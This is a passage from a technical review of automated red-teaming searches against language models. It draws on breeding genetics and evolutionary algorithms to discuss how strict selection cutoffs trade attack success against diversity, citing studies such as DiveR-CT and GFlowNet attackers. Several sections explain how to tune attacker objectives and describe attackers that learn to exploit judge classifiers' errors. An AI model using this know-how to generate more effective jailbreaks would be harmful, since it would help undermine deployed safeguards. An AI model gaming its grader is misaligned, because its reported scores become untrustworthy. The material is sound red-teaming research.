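| 5 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 13–14 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 20 |
| 50 | 10.3 | 25.8 | 25.4 | 32 |
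| 100 | 10.3 | 27.8 | 34.6 | 41 |

The search that keeps 5 attacks leads after five rounds but has almost stopped by the twentieth. A tester who compared these settings in a five-round trial would choose the one that does worst over 50 rounds. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* also found in experiments that strong early performance did not reliably predict how well a language model did in the long run.

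### Tests on fruit flies and beetles

In *The effects of population size and selection intensity*, Jones, Frankham and Barker (1968) tested Robertson's first theory on fruit flies. They bred flies for more abdominal bristles over 50 generations. Their lines had 10, 20 or 40 pairs of parents, chosen from the top 10%, 20% or 40%, and they kept unselected lines as controls.

Total gain generally rose with N·i. Among lines with the same number of flies scored, weaker selection gave more gain over the whole experiment, but the share kept affected gain much less than the number scored did. When the researchers cut the number of parents in some lines after 16 generations without changing the selection intensity, those lines fell behind immediately and gained much less afterwards.

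The detailed predictions were less accurate. Lines under the same treatment often ended with very different results, particularly those with 10 or 20 pairs, and progress sometimes came in waves. Much of the gain seemed to come from a few genes with large effects, whereas the usual models assume many genes with small effects.

Frankham later used the same data to test the 1970 extension. He compared lines with equal numbers of flies scored at generations 12, 25, 35 and 50, and multiplied the fly counts by 0.7 to allow for effective population size. With these adjusted counts, the predicted best share ranged from 5%, for 12 generations and 280 candidates, to 28%, for 50 generations and 70 candidates.

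The lines ranked as predicted in six of the seven comparisons at ratios up to about 0.18, but in none of the five at higher ratios. At a ratio of 0.36, for example, the predicted best share was 19%, but the lines that kept 20% did worse than both those that kept 10% and those that kept 40%.

Frankham considered several explanations. All the mismatches at high ratios came after 25 or more generations, when random differences between lines were large. Genes close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which slightly raises the best share to keep. Genes with large effects also raise it, because selection uses up their variation sooner.

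Frankham thought the most likely explanation was that strict selection lowers the effective population size by more than his correction allowed. Hill's *Impact of selection on effective population size* explains why. Relatives resemble one another, so the relatives of a chosen animal are also more likely to pass the cutoff, and a few families supply most of the descendants. Frankham put the effective size at roughly 45% of the actual number of parents when breeders keep the top 10%, 65% when they keep the top 20%, and 79% when they keep the top 40%. He pointed out that this reduction should have hurt the 10% lines most, but they did not do badly.

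Jones (1969), in *Effects of Artificial Selection on Rates of Inbreeding*, observed that the effective population size of three fly lines was generally lowest while they were improving fastest. A search log may likewise look healthiest, with scores climbing quickly, just when candidates increasingly descend from a few ancestors.

Ruano, Orozco and López-Fanjul ran a cleaner test on flour beetles in *The effect of different selection intensities on selection response in egg-laying* (1975). They scored about 200 females per generation in every line and kept the best 5%, 10%, 20%, 33% or 50%, depending on the line, for 32 generations. The lines that kept 5% gained about 4.1 eggs per generation in the first half of the experiment and 1.3 in the second. The lines that kept 50% gained 1.7 in both halves.

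The 10% lines ranked first from generation 20 to 25, and the 20% lines ranked first after that. Both results agree with Robertson's extended theory, which put the best share at about 10% for 25 generations and between 10% and 20% for 32. The final differences were small, however, and those among the four strictest treatments were not significant. One of the two 5% lines stopped improving at generation 15 while the other continued, so very strict selection also made the outcome less predictable.

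### A rule for setting the share

With 100 single-parent attacks per round, these results suggest keeping about a tenth of the attacks in a search of five to ten rounds, a fifth for twenty rounds and a third for fifty. For other sizes, the ratio of rounds to attacks per round gives a rough conversion. Ten rounds of 20 attacks have the same ratio as fifty rounds of 100, so the search should keep about a third, or 6 or 7 attacks. Ten rounds of 1,000 attacks have a much lower ratio, and the best share is about 3%, which still leaves about 30 parents.

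The number kept doesn't need to be exact. In the twenty-round example, keeping half or twice the best number reduces the gain by about 15%. The fly experiment supports the predicted rankings only up to a ratio of 0.18, which corresponds to about nine rounds of 100 single-parent attacks. For longer searches the exact percentages are doubtful, but there is some evidence for keeping more, because the 40% lines of flies did better than predicted at high ratios. Uneven contributions from parents are another reason to round up.

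If a red team doesn't know when its search will end, it can use James's method of discounting later gains instead of a fixed number of rounds. The discount can represent the chance that the project stops after any given round. With 100 attacks per round and a 5% chance of stopping after each round, the single-parent version of his formula gives a best share of about 24%.

A search with a fixed end can do slightly better by becoming stricter as it goes. James reports that Robertson favoured this approach in 1970 because less future progress remains to protect as the deadline nears. In the twenty-round example, the best schedule keeps about 30 attacks in the first round, 21 in the eleventh, 9 in the eighteenth and 1 in the last. This raises the total gain from 18.0 to about 19.0 points.

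A fixed score cutoff does the reverse, and the default rule in *ToxSearch* does too, though more mildly. A tester who keeps a percentage of attacks can instead lower that percentage towards the end for the small extra gain.

### Where a search differs from a herd

Robertson's limit applies only to the variation present at the start, but a language model supplies new variation in every round. Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, added mutation to the theory and found that a large population need not reach a plateau. The population's long-run rate of gain is still proportional to N·i, so keeping half remains best in a very long programme. The share kept should be smaller if mutations that improve the trait also tend to reduce the animal's fitness.

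In Hill's model, mutations contribute little for the first 20 or so generations because they are rare and start as single copies. New attack families should contribute much sooner if the attacker can write one in a single step. A bottleneck then does less lasting damage, as Hill concluded for long breeding programmes in which the population is large after the bottleneck. But this helps only with families that the attacker reinvents. Shelar and Desell's best prompts grew more alike even though a language model was writing new ones throughout.

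Searches that use language models to write programs give some idea of how far the breeding results carry over. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compares ways of choosing parent programs on a circle-packing problem. Always rewriting the best program did worse than choosing parents at random in a way that favored high scorers and adjusted for how many offspring each already had. Ignoring scores did worst. This fits the theory, in which both extremes of selection are poor for a long search.

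*LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026) varies which earlier attempts, or parents, the model sees when it writes the next one. Showing it the five best gave about the same result as showing it only the best. A strategy that kept a diverse set beat the five best by a factor of 1.30, though much of its lead came from one type of problem. The number of parents may matter less than how different they are. Breeding theory mostly takes that difference for granted because it assumes that parents are a random sample of the variation.

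Language-model searches may also make most of their progress well before their budgets run out. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) analysed 60 program-writing searches of 100 generations each and found that most of the improvement came early. If a red-teaming search behaves like this, a cutoff chosen for all 100 rounds would reduce early gains without producing later ones. Overly strict selection could also cause this pattern, so a tester should try a more lenient setting over the full length before shortening the search.

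Animal breeding also differs from attack searches in that mating combines two parents' genes in new ways, which restores some of the variation that selection removed. *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain* (2024) calculates this for an extreme case in which every selected egg or sperm cell has exactly the same genetic value. Selection leaves no variance in that value, and one round of random recombination restores half of the original amount. A search that builds each attack from one parent can't restore variation this way. If one lineage has a good opening and another a good ending, they compete, and a strict cutoff may eliminate one before any attack has both.

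Some searches combine attacks. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the standard method in program evolution, in which a language model reads two or more parent programs and merges their ideas. In one of Shelar and Desell's designs, a network of similar prompts determines which ones can be combined. A search that combines attacks can probably tolerate a stricter cutoff than one that rewrites single prompts, although a model asked to merge two attacks may copy most of one.

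Reinforcement learning fits the theory least well. It doesn't keep a set of parents, so the table of best parent counts doesn't apply. There may still be a tradeoff between early gain and later variety, but measuring it requires experiments on trained attackers.

The largest practical difference from breeding is that a red-teaming program can store every attack it has scored. A breeder can recover a lost gene version only if someone has kept a separate stock, and animals are expensive to keep. Robertson pointed out that unselected stocks need the most care because their useful genes are still rare and easy to lose. For a red team, this means the complete first round is worth saving, including the attacks that failed the cutoff.

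Storage also makes it possible to combine separate searches. Robertson showed that a breeder can select several small lines until they stop improving, cross them, and continue with a proportionally larger N·i. If the genes' effects are additive, the expected limit is the same as if the breeder had used the larger value throughout. Similarly, if a strict search for attacks retains a certain rare family 40% of the time, at least one of five independent searches will retain it 92% of the time. A more lenient search can then start from their pooled results.

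Stored attacks need protection when they return to the search. Hill doubted that old breeding stock was always worth keeping, since it might take many generations to catch up with a population that had improved in the meantime. Similarly, an attack from the first round will tend to score below those chosen as parents in the thirtieth, and a single cutoff for all attacks will discard it again before the attacker has had time to develop it. An archive avoids this by comparing each attack only with others of the same kind.

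## When stricter selection costs diversity and when it does not

Breeding theory explains how a population with few parents loses variety by chance. Selection also removes variety directly, because the descendants of high scorers replace the rest of the population. Researchers have measured how fast this happens in evolutionary algorithms under different selection rules. In most of their results, but not all, stricter selection leaves a less varied population.

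### How quickly one candidate fills the population

Suppose a population contains a single best candidate and the algorithm copies candidates without changing them. Rudolph defines the *takeover time* as the expected number of rounds until every member of the population is a copy of that candidate.

Truncation selection keeps the top fraction p of n candidates. If the algorithm copies the survivors equally, each gets 1/p copies. The best candidate always survives, so its share of the population grows by a factor of 1/p per round, from 1/n to 1 in ln n / ln(1/p) rounds.

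Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived takeover times for several other rules. With 1,000 candidates, the formulas give:

| Selection rule | Takeover time | Rounds for n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation, keeping 50% | ln n / ln(1/p) | 10 |
| Truncation, keeping 10% | ln n / ln(1/p) | 3 |
| Tournaments of 2 | (ln n + ln(ln n)) / ln s | 12.8 |
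| Tournaments of 10 | (ln n + ln(ln n)) / ln s | 3.8 |
| Genitor, strongest setting | ln(n − 1) / 2 | 3.5 |
| Proportional selection | n·ln n − 1 | about 6,900 |

In tournaments of size s, a rare best candidate enters about s tournaments per round and wins them all, so its copies multiply by s. Growth slows once the copies start competing against each other, which is why tournaments of 2 take longer to fill the population with copies than keeping the best half does. The Genitor algorithm replaces the worst candidate, one at a time, and the table counts 1,000 replacements as a round.

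Under proportional selection, each candidate's chance of reproducing is proportional to its score. The table is for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best candidate scores only 0.1% more than the second best and takes thousands of rounds to displace the latter.

Goldberg and Deb blamed Genitor's tendency to converge too early on how fast copies of a leading candidate multiply. A leading candidate usually has some poor parts as well as good ones. When its copies fill the population, they displace the candidates that carried better versions of those parts, and only mutation can then bring those versions back. As one remedy, Goldberg and Deb considered starting with weak selection and gradually strengthening it, much as Robertson favoured for breeding programmes with a fixed end.

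A red-teaming search rewrites attacks instead of copying them, so takeover time measures how soon all the attacks descend from the best one. If a search keeps the top 10% of 1,000 attacks each round, and rewrites of the best attack continue to outscore the others, all 1,000 could descend from that attack after three rounds. How similar they are by then depends on how much the attacker changes them.

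### Experiments that varied the selection rule

*An Empirical Comparison of Selection Methods in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hancock, 1994) measured how fast populations converged in three simplified problems. The first involved selection alone, the second added mutation, and the third also added errors in the scores.

Roulette-wheel selection and stochastic universal sampling can use the same selection probabilities but draw parents differently. Roulette-wheel selection draws each parent separately, so a candidate may get many more or fewer copies than expected. Stochastic universal sampling spaces the draws evenly, so each candidate gets its expected number, rounded up or down. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) reports that in Hancock's test, the best candidates multiplied faster with even spacing, yet the lowest score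 in the population also stayed lower, so weak candidates survived longer. The paper adds that Hancock gave no statistical analysis. A wide range of scores also doesn't guarantee many kinds of candidate.

Affenzeller, Winkler and colleagues measured diversity more directly in *Genetic Algorithms and Genetic Programming* (2009). For routing problems, they defined the similarity of two routes as the share of stop-to-stop links the routes have in common, and averaged it over all pairs. *On the Influence of Selection Schemes on the Genetic Diversity* (2009) also uses pairwise similarity on routing problems.

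Affenzeller and colleagues compared proportional selection with stricter selection by tournaments of three on two delivery problems with 75 customers each. Proportional selection left routes with few links in common, while tournaments made them more alike. Despite this diversity, the best routes from proportional selection were on average 1.3% to 6.9% longer than the best known ones, depending on the problem and the type of mutation, compared with 0.7% to 1.2% for tournaments.

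They also evolved formulas to predict a diesel engine's nitrogen-oxide emissions and to classify thyroid patients. Two of the four rules they compared used *offspring selection*, which compares each new candidate with its parents. In the strict version, every new candidate has to beat the better parent. The soft version sets a lower standard and lets some candidates into the next generation even if they don't meet it.

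| Selection rule | Final similarity, engine | Final similarity, thyroid | Prediction error, engine | Accuracy, thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.52 | 0.34 | 5.02 | 96.8% |
| Soft offspring selection | 0.53 | 0.70 | 2.92 | 97.7% |
| Tournaments of 3 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 3.01 | 97.6% |
| Strict offspring selection | 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.12 | 98.0% |

The strictest rule produced the best formulas, but the formulas in each population were almost identical. This suits an engineer who needs one good formula better than a red team that needs many different attacks. The soft rule may be a better model for red teaming. On both problems, it did about as well as tournaments and produced more varied populations, although it had to evaluate two and a half to three times as many candidates. The strict runs were bound to end in near-uniform populations because they continued until the program could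 hardly produce a candidate that beat its parents.

Before that point, strict offspring selection lost diversity gradually. On a 200-city travelling-salesman problem, similarity rose steeply within a few rounds under a standard algorithm, but slowly and steadily under strict offspring selection. This is partly because each round of offspring selection tries many more candidates. The choice of parents probably matters too, because offspring selection picked them at random. A low scorer was as likely to have offspring as the leader, and those offspring only had to beat their own parents. A red-teaming search could apply the same kind of cutoff by keeping a rewrite if it scores higher than the attack it came from, which would give rare families of attacks time to improve.

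Affenzeller and colleagues evolved formulas in five separate populations of 200. When the populations stayed isolated, the average final similarity between formulas from different populations was 0.36 to 0.37 under tournaments and 0.37 to 0.39 under strict offspring selection, so strictness hardly affected it. When the program regularly copied the best 5% of each population into another population, similarity rose to between 0.53 and 0.60. A team that runs several strict searches can therefore keep much of the variety between them if it doesn't regularly share the best attacks among them.

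### Why the curves from one run can mislead

The experiments above compared separate runs under different rules. In *Threshold-Based Selection for Continuous Optimization*, Khalili (2026) shows that checking whether diversity fell as selection got stricter within a single run can prove little.

Khalili's algorithm keeps 30 candidate solutions to a numerical problem. Each has a *strength*, which depends largely on its rank, and a *pressure*, which rises during the run on a preset schedule. The algorithm replaces a candidate only when its pressure exceeds its strength, so rising pressure works like a stricter cutoff. A loss of diversity in the population also raises the pressure.

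In the recorded runs, diversity and pressure had a correlation of about −0.9. To test whether the diversity term was responsible, Khalili repeated the runs with the same random seeds and the term switched off. The correlation stayed just as strong, at −0.91 on problems with 10 variables and −0.92 on problems with 30, compared with −0.90 and −0.89 with the term on. Pressure rises on schedule and diversity falls as the candidates converge, and two series that trend in opposite directions will correlate strongly whether or not either affects the other.

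Switching the term off reduced a measure of late replacements from 0.567 to 0.400, but with no detectable change in the final error. The experiment removed the influence of diversity on pressure, so it doesn't measure how strongly pressure reduces diversity. Measuring that would take runs with different pressure schedules.

It is easy to make the same mistake with red-teaming logs, and the misleading correlation can have either sign. Under a fixed cutoff, selection weakens as attacks improve. If diversity fell over the same rounds, weaker selection would appear to narrow the search. In *ToxSearch*, the cutoff rises with the best score, so a higher cutoff would appear to cause the same loss of diversity.

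To measure the cutoff's effect, a tester needs several separate runs at each cutoff, with the same starting prompts and all other settings unchanged. It is usually fairest to compare runs after equal numbers of attacks, since a round may take more attacks under one cutoff than another. Comparing them at equal average scores is also useful. A strict search may look narrower after 1,000 attacks simply because it has progressed further, and a lenient one might be just as narrow by the time it reaches the same score.

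### A model in which stronger selection increases diversity

Schertzer and Wences (2023), in *Relative vs absolute fitness in a population genetics model*, describe a population that can become more diverse as selection gets stronger. Their model is a noisy version of the *N-branching random walk*, in which N individuals are points on a line and an individual's position is its fitness. Each generation has three steps:

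1. **Reproduction.** Every individual has offspring at random positions around its own. A few land above it and a great many below. (The model allows infinitely many offspring, which makes it exactly solvable.)
2. **Truncation.** Only the best N^γ offspring survive, where γ is greater than 1. With N = 1,000 and γ = 2, a million survive.
3. **Noisy selection.** The model draws N of the survivors at random, with weights proportional to e^(βy), where y is an individual's fitness. If β is 0, the draw ignores fitness. As β increases, the draw comes closer to taking the N best.

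Schertzer and Wences measure diversity by tracing two random individuals back to their most recent common ancestor. The longer ago it lived, the more mutations can accumulate between them. When β is below a critical value, 1 − 1/γ, the common ancestor lived about 1/β generations ago, regardless of population size. When β is above that value (and at most 1), it lived about χ·ln N generations ago, where χ = (1 − γ(1 − β))/β.

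With γ = 2, the critical value is 0.5, and these large-population formulas give:

| Selection strength (β) | Generations to common ancestor, N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.90 | 6.1 | 12.3 |

Diversity falls as selection strengthens towards the critical value and then rises again. Fitness, meanwhile, improves faster with every increase in β.

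The size of the fittest individuals' lead explains this. An individual's expected share of the next generation is proportional to e^x, where x is its fitness, so only differences in fitness between parents affect their shares. Among the offspring that survive truncation, the one ranked i has roughly 1/i the reproductive weight of the best.

Strong selection keeps nearly all the top-ranked offspring, whose weights are about 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. These weights shrink slowly, so many individuals contribute to the next generation. With 1,000 such parents, the first would contribute about 13% of it. Weak selection misses most of the top ranks and samples sparsely from the much larger number below. The few higher-ranked individuals it picks have much larger weights than the others, so they produce much of the next generation. At β = 0.4, two individuals have a 40% chance of sharing a parent.

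In this model, the number of parents is always N, and stronger selection means a less random choice among the survivors. A stricter cutoff in a red-teaming search often means fewer parents, so the result gives no reason to expect more variety from keeping 5 attacks instead of 50. It is more relevant to a search that always keeps 50 attacks and chooses them more or less carefully from a large pool. Even in such a search, an older common ancestor only gives attacks more time to diverge, and they may still belong to one family.

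### When a stricter cutoff will narrow a search

A stricter cutoff is most likely to narrow a search when it leaves fewer parents and all attacks compete in one pool. How much it narrows the search then depends on mutation, population size and noise.

Stricter selection reduces diversity only if mutation is slow compared with the rate at which selected candidates take over the population. In one travelling-salesman run with 100 candidates, Affenzeller and colleagues tracked the 130 links that make up the best possible route. Between rounds 100 and 200, about 15 of the links spread to every candidate and the other 115 disappeared. Mutation recovered most of the lost links, but this took roughly another 20,000 rounds.

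A language model can make larger changes. Suppose each rewrite has a 5% chance of moving to a different attack family and never moves back. If one attack's descendants fill the population after three rounds, 86% of them are still in its family. If the chance is 30%, only 34% are. At the higher rate, a strict cutoff would reduce the number of ancestors much more than the number of families, provided the rewrites that change family score well enough to pass.

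A larger population does little to slow takeover. For an algorithm that keeps the best tenth, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raises the takeover time only from three rounds to six. A larger population does much more to reduce random loss, or *drift*. *Genetic Drift in Genetic Algorithm Selection Schemes* (Rogers and Prügel-Bennett, 1999) measures drift by the change in score variance when selection ignores the scores. With independent random draws, a population of n candidates loses an average of 1/n of its score variance per round, as in the single-parent breeding formula. That is 5% with 20 candidates and 0.1% with 1,000.

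In a large population, selection causes most of the loss of diversity, and a stricter cutoff speeds it up. In a small population with a lenient cutoff, random drift can be as important. If 19 of 20 attacks pass, the best one would need about 58 rounds to take over the population, while random draws alone would leave all attacks descended from a single ancestor after about 40. Gulayeva and colleagues warn that weak selection can lead to premature convergence through such drift. Drawing parents evenly would help prevent this, but loosening the cutoff further would not.

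A strict cutoff narrows the search even when the scores are noisy. Suppose the scores are pure noise and a search keeps 10 of 100 attacks, then draws the parent of each rewrite at random from those 10. Two attacks in the next round have a one-in-ten chance of sharing a parent, so their most recent common ancestor is about 10 rounds back on average. If the search keeps 50, the average is about 50 rounds. The stricter search therefore loses variety faster without selecting better attacks.

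Noise does more harm if the search retains old attacks. Hancock found that scoring errors had very little effect on algorithms that replaced the whole population each round, but affected those that kept parents much more. If a retained attack got one lucky score, the program can keep rewriting that attack for many rounds unless it scores it again.

Noise can also change which attacks a stricter cutoff favours. Ackley shows in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* that, for an infinite population, proportional selection favours the highest average score, while truncation favours candidates according to order statistics, such as the score they exceed a tenth of the time. An attack that always scores 0.6 always passes a cutoff of 0.5 but never passes one of 0.8. An attack that scores 1.0 on a third of its attempts and 0 on the rest has a lower average but can pass at 0.8.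 Raising the cutoff may therefore replace some attack families with others without changing the number of families.

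## Deciding whether to maximise the score or only require a pass

Once an attack passes the cutoff, a search can keep raising its score or look for different attacks. The search's *objective*, the quantity it is designed to increase, determines which it does. A search can **maximise** the judge's score, or it can **require** a set score and reward variety among the attacks that reach it. It can also **sample in proportion to reward**, so that better attacks appear more often but weaker ones are still included.

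Suppose an attacker can write four attacks. The table shows how often it would write each one under a simple version of each objective.

| Attack's score | Maximise | Require 0.7, equal shares | In proportion to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 0% | 33% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 33% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Maximising gives the highest average score, 0.95, compared with 0.87 and 0.82 for the other two, but a gap of 0.05 is enough to eliminate the second attack. With a cutoff of 0.7, the top three attacks all pass, so that gap no longer matters.

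The cutoff does not guarantee the equal shares in the third column. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that under a pass/fail reward, repeating one passing output earns the same reward as using all of them. Encouraging variety therefore requires another term in the objective, which Tava's attacker did not have.

For a red team that wants to find many kinds of failure, requiring a minimum score usually makes more sense than maximising it. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difference between a score of 0.96 and one of 0.83 hardly matters. Classifiers make mistakes, so a person might find the lower-scoring answer worse, and the score often reflects the classifier's confidence rather than how severe the harm is. The argument is weaker when the judge grades severity, as the one in Strands Evals does. With such a judge, a team that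 needs to know the worst case has a reason to keep raising the score.

### Fixed weights and required levels

A common way to encourage variety is to add it to the reward. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) is the usual baseline. Its attacker's reward is the judge's score plus bonuses for unpredictability and for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording and meaning, minus a penalty for drifting far from ordinary language. Each term has a fixed weight.

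Fixed weights allow a search to trade variety for success. *AutoRISE* (2026) scores its search on a weighted total, in which the success rate counts for 60% and the average difference between prompts for 10%. A rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate adds 0.06, which offsets a fall of 0.6 in average difference. The total also rewards novelty and coverage of harm categories and targets, which limits the loss of variety, but each of these counts for only 10%.

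The effect of adding a diversity term can also be hard to predict. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added one to a pass/fail reward in two set-ups. In the first, the attacker became slightly less successful on the kinds of task it had trained on but more successful on others, and its successful attacks were more varied. In the second, which had performed best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded.

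Zhao and colleagues replace the fixed weight on the judge's score with a requirement that the attacker's average score reach a set level. The attacker maximises novelty and the other bonuses subject to that requirement and a similar one that limits gibberish.

To enforce the level, the program adjusts the weight on the judge's score during training. The weight starts at 1, rises while the average score is below the level, and falls while it is above. If the required level is 0.7 and a batch averages 0.5, the published formula raises a weight of 1 by about 4% (ignoring momentum, which carries over part of the previous change). The program then divides all the weights by their sum. With the gibberish weight at 1, novelty and the other bonuses would get 10% of the total if the score weight were 8, and 40% if it were 0.5.

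The weight lags behind the average, so the two rise and fall in waves. Zhao and colleagues think the waves help because the attacker can move away from a topic that works when the weight is low, and may settle on a different one when the weight rises again.

This method applies its requirement to the average score, and it still rewards the attacker more for a score of 0.99 than for 0.80, even though both pass. Once the average is high enough, the program only reduces how much that difference counts. An attacker can also meet a required average of 0.7 by scoring 1.0 on 70% of its attempts and 0 on the rest.

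Zhao and colleagues also changed how they measure novelty. The curiosity-driven method compares a new prompt with the average of all earlier ones, and this average barely moves once the history is long. After 10,000 prompts, repeating the last one changes the novelty bonus by at most about 0.0002, so an attacker can find one unusual prompt and keep repeating it. The new method compares each prompt with the 16 most similar earlier ones, so the bonus is close to its minimum after 16 near-copies.

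### Results at three required levels

Zhao and colleagues' experiment is close to a test of strictness because it uses the same method at required levels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds, producing 512,000 prompts per run. They measured diversity with the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of different prompts in a sample of 1,000. The published values are presumably fractions of the sample, so 0.110 would mean about 110 different prompts.

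| Objective | ASR | Diversity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the score only | 88.5% | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven, score weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.076 |
| Require an average of 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, score weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.084 |
| Require an average of 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven, score weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.083 |
| Require an average of 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.128 |

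Raising the required level from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the attack success rate (ASR) from 48.5% to 86.9% and reduced diversity by 14%. The drop in diversity is only about one and a half times its standard error, so three seeds are too few to establish that it is real. Maximising the score alone reached almost the same ASR as the strictest requirement, but with less than a tenth of the diversity.

Much of that last gap comes from the novelty bonuses, which the maximising attacker did not have. The curiosity-driven attacker had them and reached 0.076. Two comparisons isolate the effect of replacing fixed weights with requirements. When both methods measured novelty against the 16 nearest prompts, diversity was 0.102 with fixed weights and 0.128 with requirements, at an ASR of about 48%. When both used the whole history, diversity was 0.084 with fixed weights and 0.117 with requirements, at an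 ASR of about 69%. The requirement therefore seems to have contributed more than the new novelty measure.

Lowering the fixed weight from 1.0 to 0.3 halved the attack success rate (ASR) but hardly changed diversity. The weight was also harder to set than a requirement. A weight of 0.4 gave an ASR of 69% with the original novelty measure and 48% with the new one. With a requirement, the ASR stayed close to the chosen level.

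In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, raising the required average score mainly increased the share of attacks that worked. They counted an attack as successful if it scored above 0.5, whatever the required average, and measured diversity only among those successes. If every attack had scored about 0.7, a required average of 0.7 would have produced an attack success rate (ASR) near 100%. The actual ASR was 68.6%, so most scores were probably close to 0 or 1. The experiment does not show what would happen if each attack had to score 0.9 to count.

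The models were also weak, so the exact figures are now mainly of historical interest. Attacker and target were both versions of GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, and the target's answers stopped after 20 tokens, roughly 15 words. In smaller tests against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training, the curiosity-driven attacker's ASR fell sharply at its default weight. The adjustable weight kept the ASR up, and the attacks were still more varied.

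### Testing the attacks on an unseen judge

An attacker that maximises a score can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes as well as the target's weaknesses. This is called *overoptimisation*. To test for it, Zhao and colleagues rescored all the attacks with a second classifier that none of the attackers had trained against.

The attacker that only maximised the score had a much lower attack success rate (ASR) on the second classifier than on the first. Among the other attackers, those with the highest ASR on the first classifier had the largest drop. Attackers required only to reach a threshold score did better on the second classifier than curiosity-driven attackers with a similar ASR on the first. This supports requiring only a pass instead of maximising the score.

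The evidence is weaker than it could be, because the paper names a Danish hate-speech classifier in its main text and an English one in its appendix. If the Danish classifier was used on these English prompts and answers, its scores would mean little. A red team can run the same check with little effort by saving the target's answers and scoring them with another judge.

Changing the training judge can also change what the attacker finds. With Llama Guard 2, a classifier that covers more kinds of harm, the required-level attacker found cybersecurity attacks that had not appeared in the main experiment. The curiosity-driven and maximising attackers did not find them with either judge.

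### Sampling in proportion to reward

Proportional sampling needs no fixed cutoff. Lee and colleagues trained their attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which should produce each possible output with probability R/Z, where R is the output's reward and Z is the total reward of all possible outputs (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive Teachers for Amortized Samplers*).

The reward need not equal the judge's score. Lee and colleagues use, in effect, the score raised to the power 1/β, multiplied by a term for natural wording. The constant β, called the *temperature*, controls how sharply the reward favours high scores. The four attacks from the first example would get these shares if their wording were equally natural:

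| Attack's score | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 32.8% | 59.7% | 99.6% |
| 0.90 | 31.0% | 34.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 25.9% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.30 | 10.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The temperature works as a soft cutoff. At β = 0.1, the value Lee and colleagues used in their main experiments, an attack that scores 0.93 has half the reward of one that scores 1.0, and an attack that scores 0.5 has less than a hundredth. No attack is ruled out, but the attacker will almost never write the weak ones. At β = 0.01, proportional sampling is hardly different from maximising.

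This reward also favours reliable attacks, which may not suit a red team that cares about rare failures. The program scores five answers to each prompt and averages the logarithms of the scores, so low scores have a lot of influence. If four answers score 1.0 and one scores 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.80, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.40. At β = 0.1, that prompt gets a ten-thousandth of the reward of a prompt whose answers all score 1.0.

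The wording term can outweigh the judge's score. Lee and colleagues give three example prompts with nearly identical toxicity rewards. The most natural was about 10²⁷ times as likely as the least natural under the reference language model, and the reward includes that likelihood as a factor. Lowering β gives toxicity more influence, but the attacker may then exploit the judge's errors with unnatural prompts.

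When Lee and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet produced either effective attacks with little variety or varied attacks that seldom worked. They solved this with the hard cutoff before the second training stage, set at a toxicity score of 0.7 and a log-likelihood of −100. The second stage resets the attacker to its state before the first stage and trains it to imitate the prompts that passed. Against Gemma-2b-it, this raised the success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%. The results also depended much less on the temperature.

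The second stage is short, taking about two hours in one case after nearly 42 hours of first-stage training, but it needs a first stage that finds passing prompts. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the GFlowNet found 9,021 of them, while a curiosity-driven attacker found none. Lee and colleagues also reused the saved prompts for a new target by scoring them again, applying the cutoff and repeating only the second stage.

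A cutoff of 0.7 does not protect against a bad judge. When a hate-speech classifier was the judge, the attacker learned to write hateful-sounding prompts that the target refused. The classifier scored four published examples between 0.72 and 0.96, so all four would have passed. Llama Guard, a classifier built to check chatbots, scored them at 0.02 or less.

More recent work tries to make proportional training more dependable. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that an earlier method, FlowRL, failed to converge on red teaming, where rewards are rare and noisy. GFlowRL, which removes FlowRL's unstable estimate of the total reward, trained reliably. Its average ASR@1 was 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points above that of the strongest earlier method on two standard sets of harmful requests. Stable training matters more with a stricter cutoff, because rewards become rarer.

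*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches proportional sampling by a different route. It argues that maximising average reward causes the narrowing, and that penalties for straying from the original model only limit it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability of producing it, so an attack that the attacker writes ten times as often as another with the same original reward gets a tenth of the reward each time.

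### Training the target to refuse what the search has found

Proportional sampling can still miss whole kinds of attack, because a model can only learn the reward of attacks it has tried. Kim and colleagues explain that most exploration methods make small changes to what the model already does, so they tend to find new groups of outputs close to the old ones. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that Lee and colleagues' method, which starts from 3,003 known toxic prompts, gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of attack.

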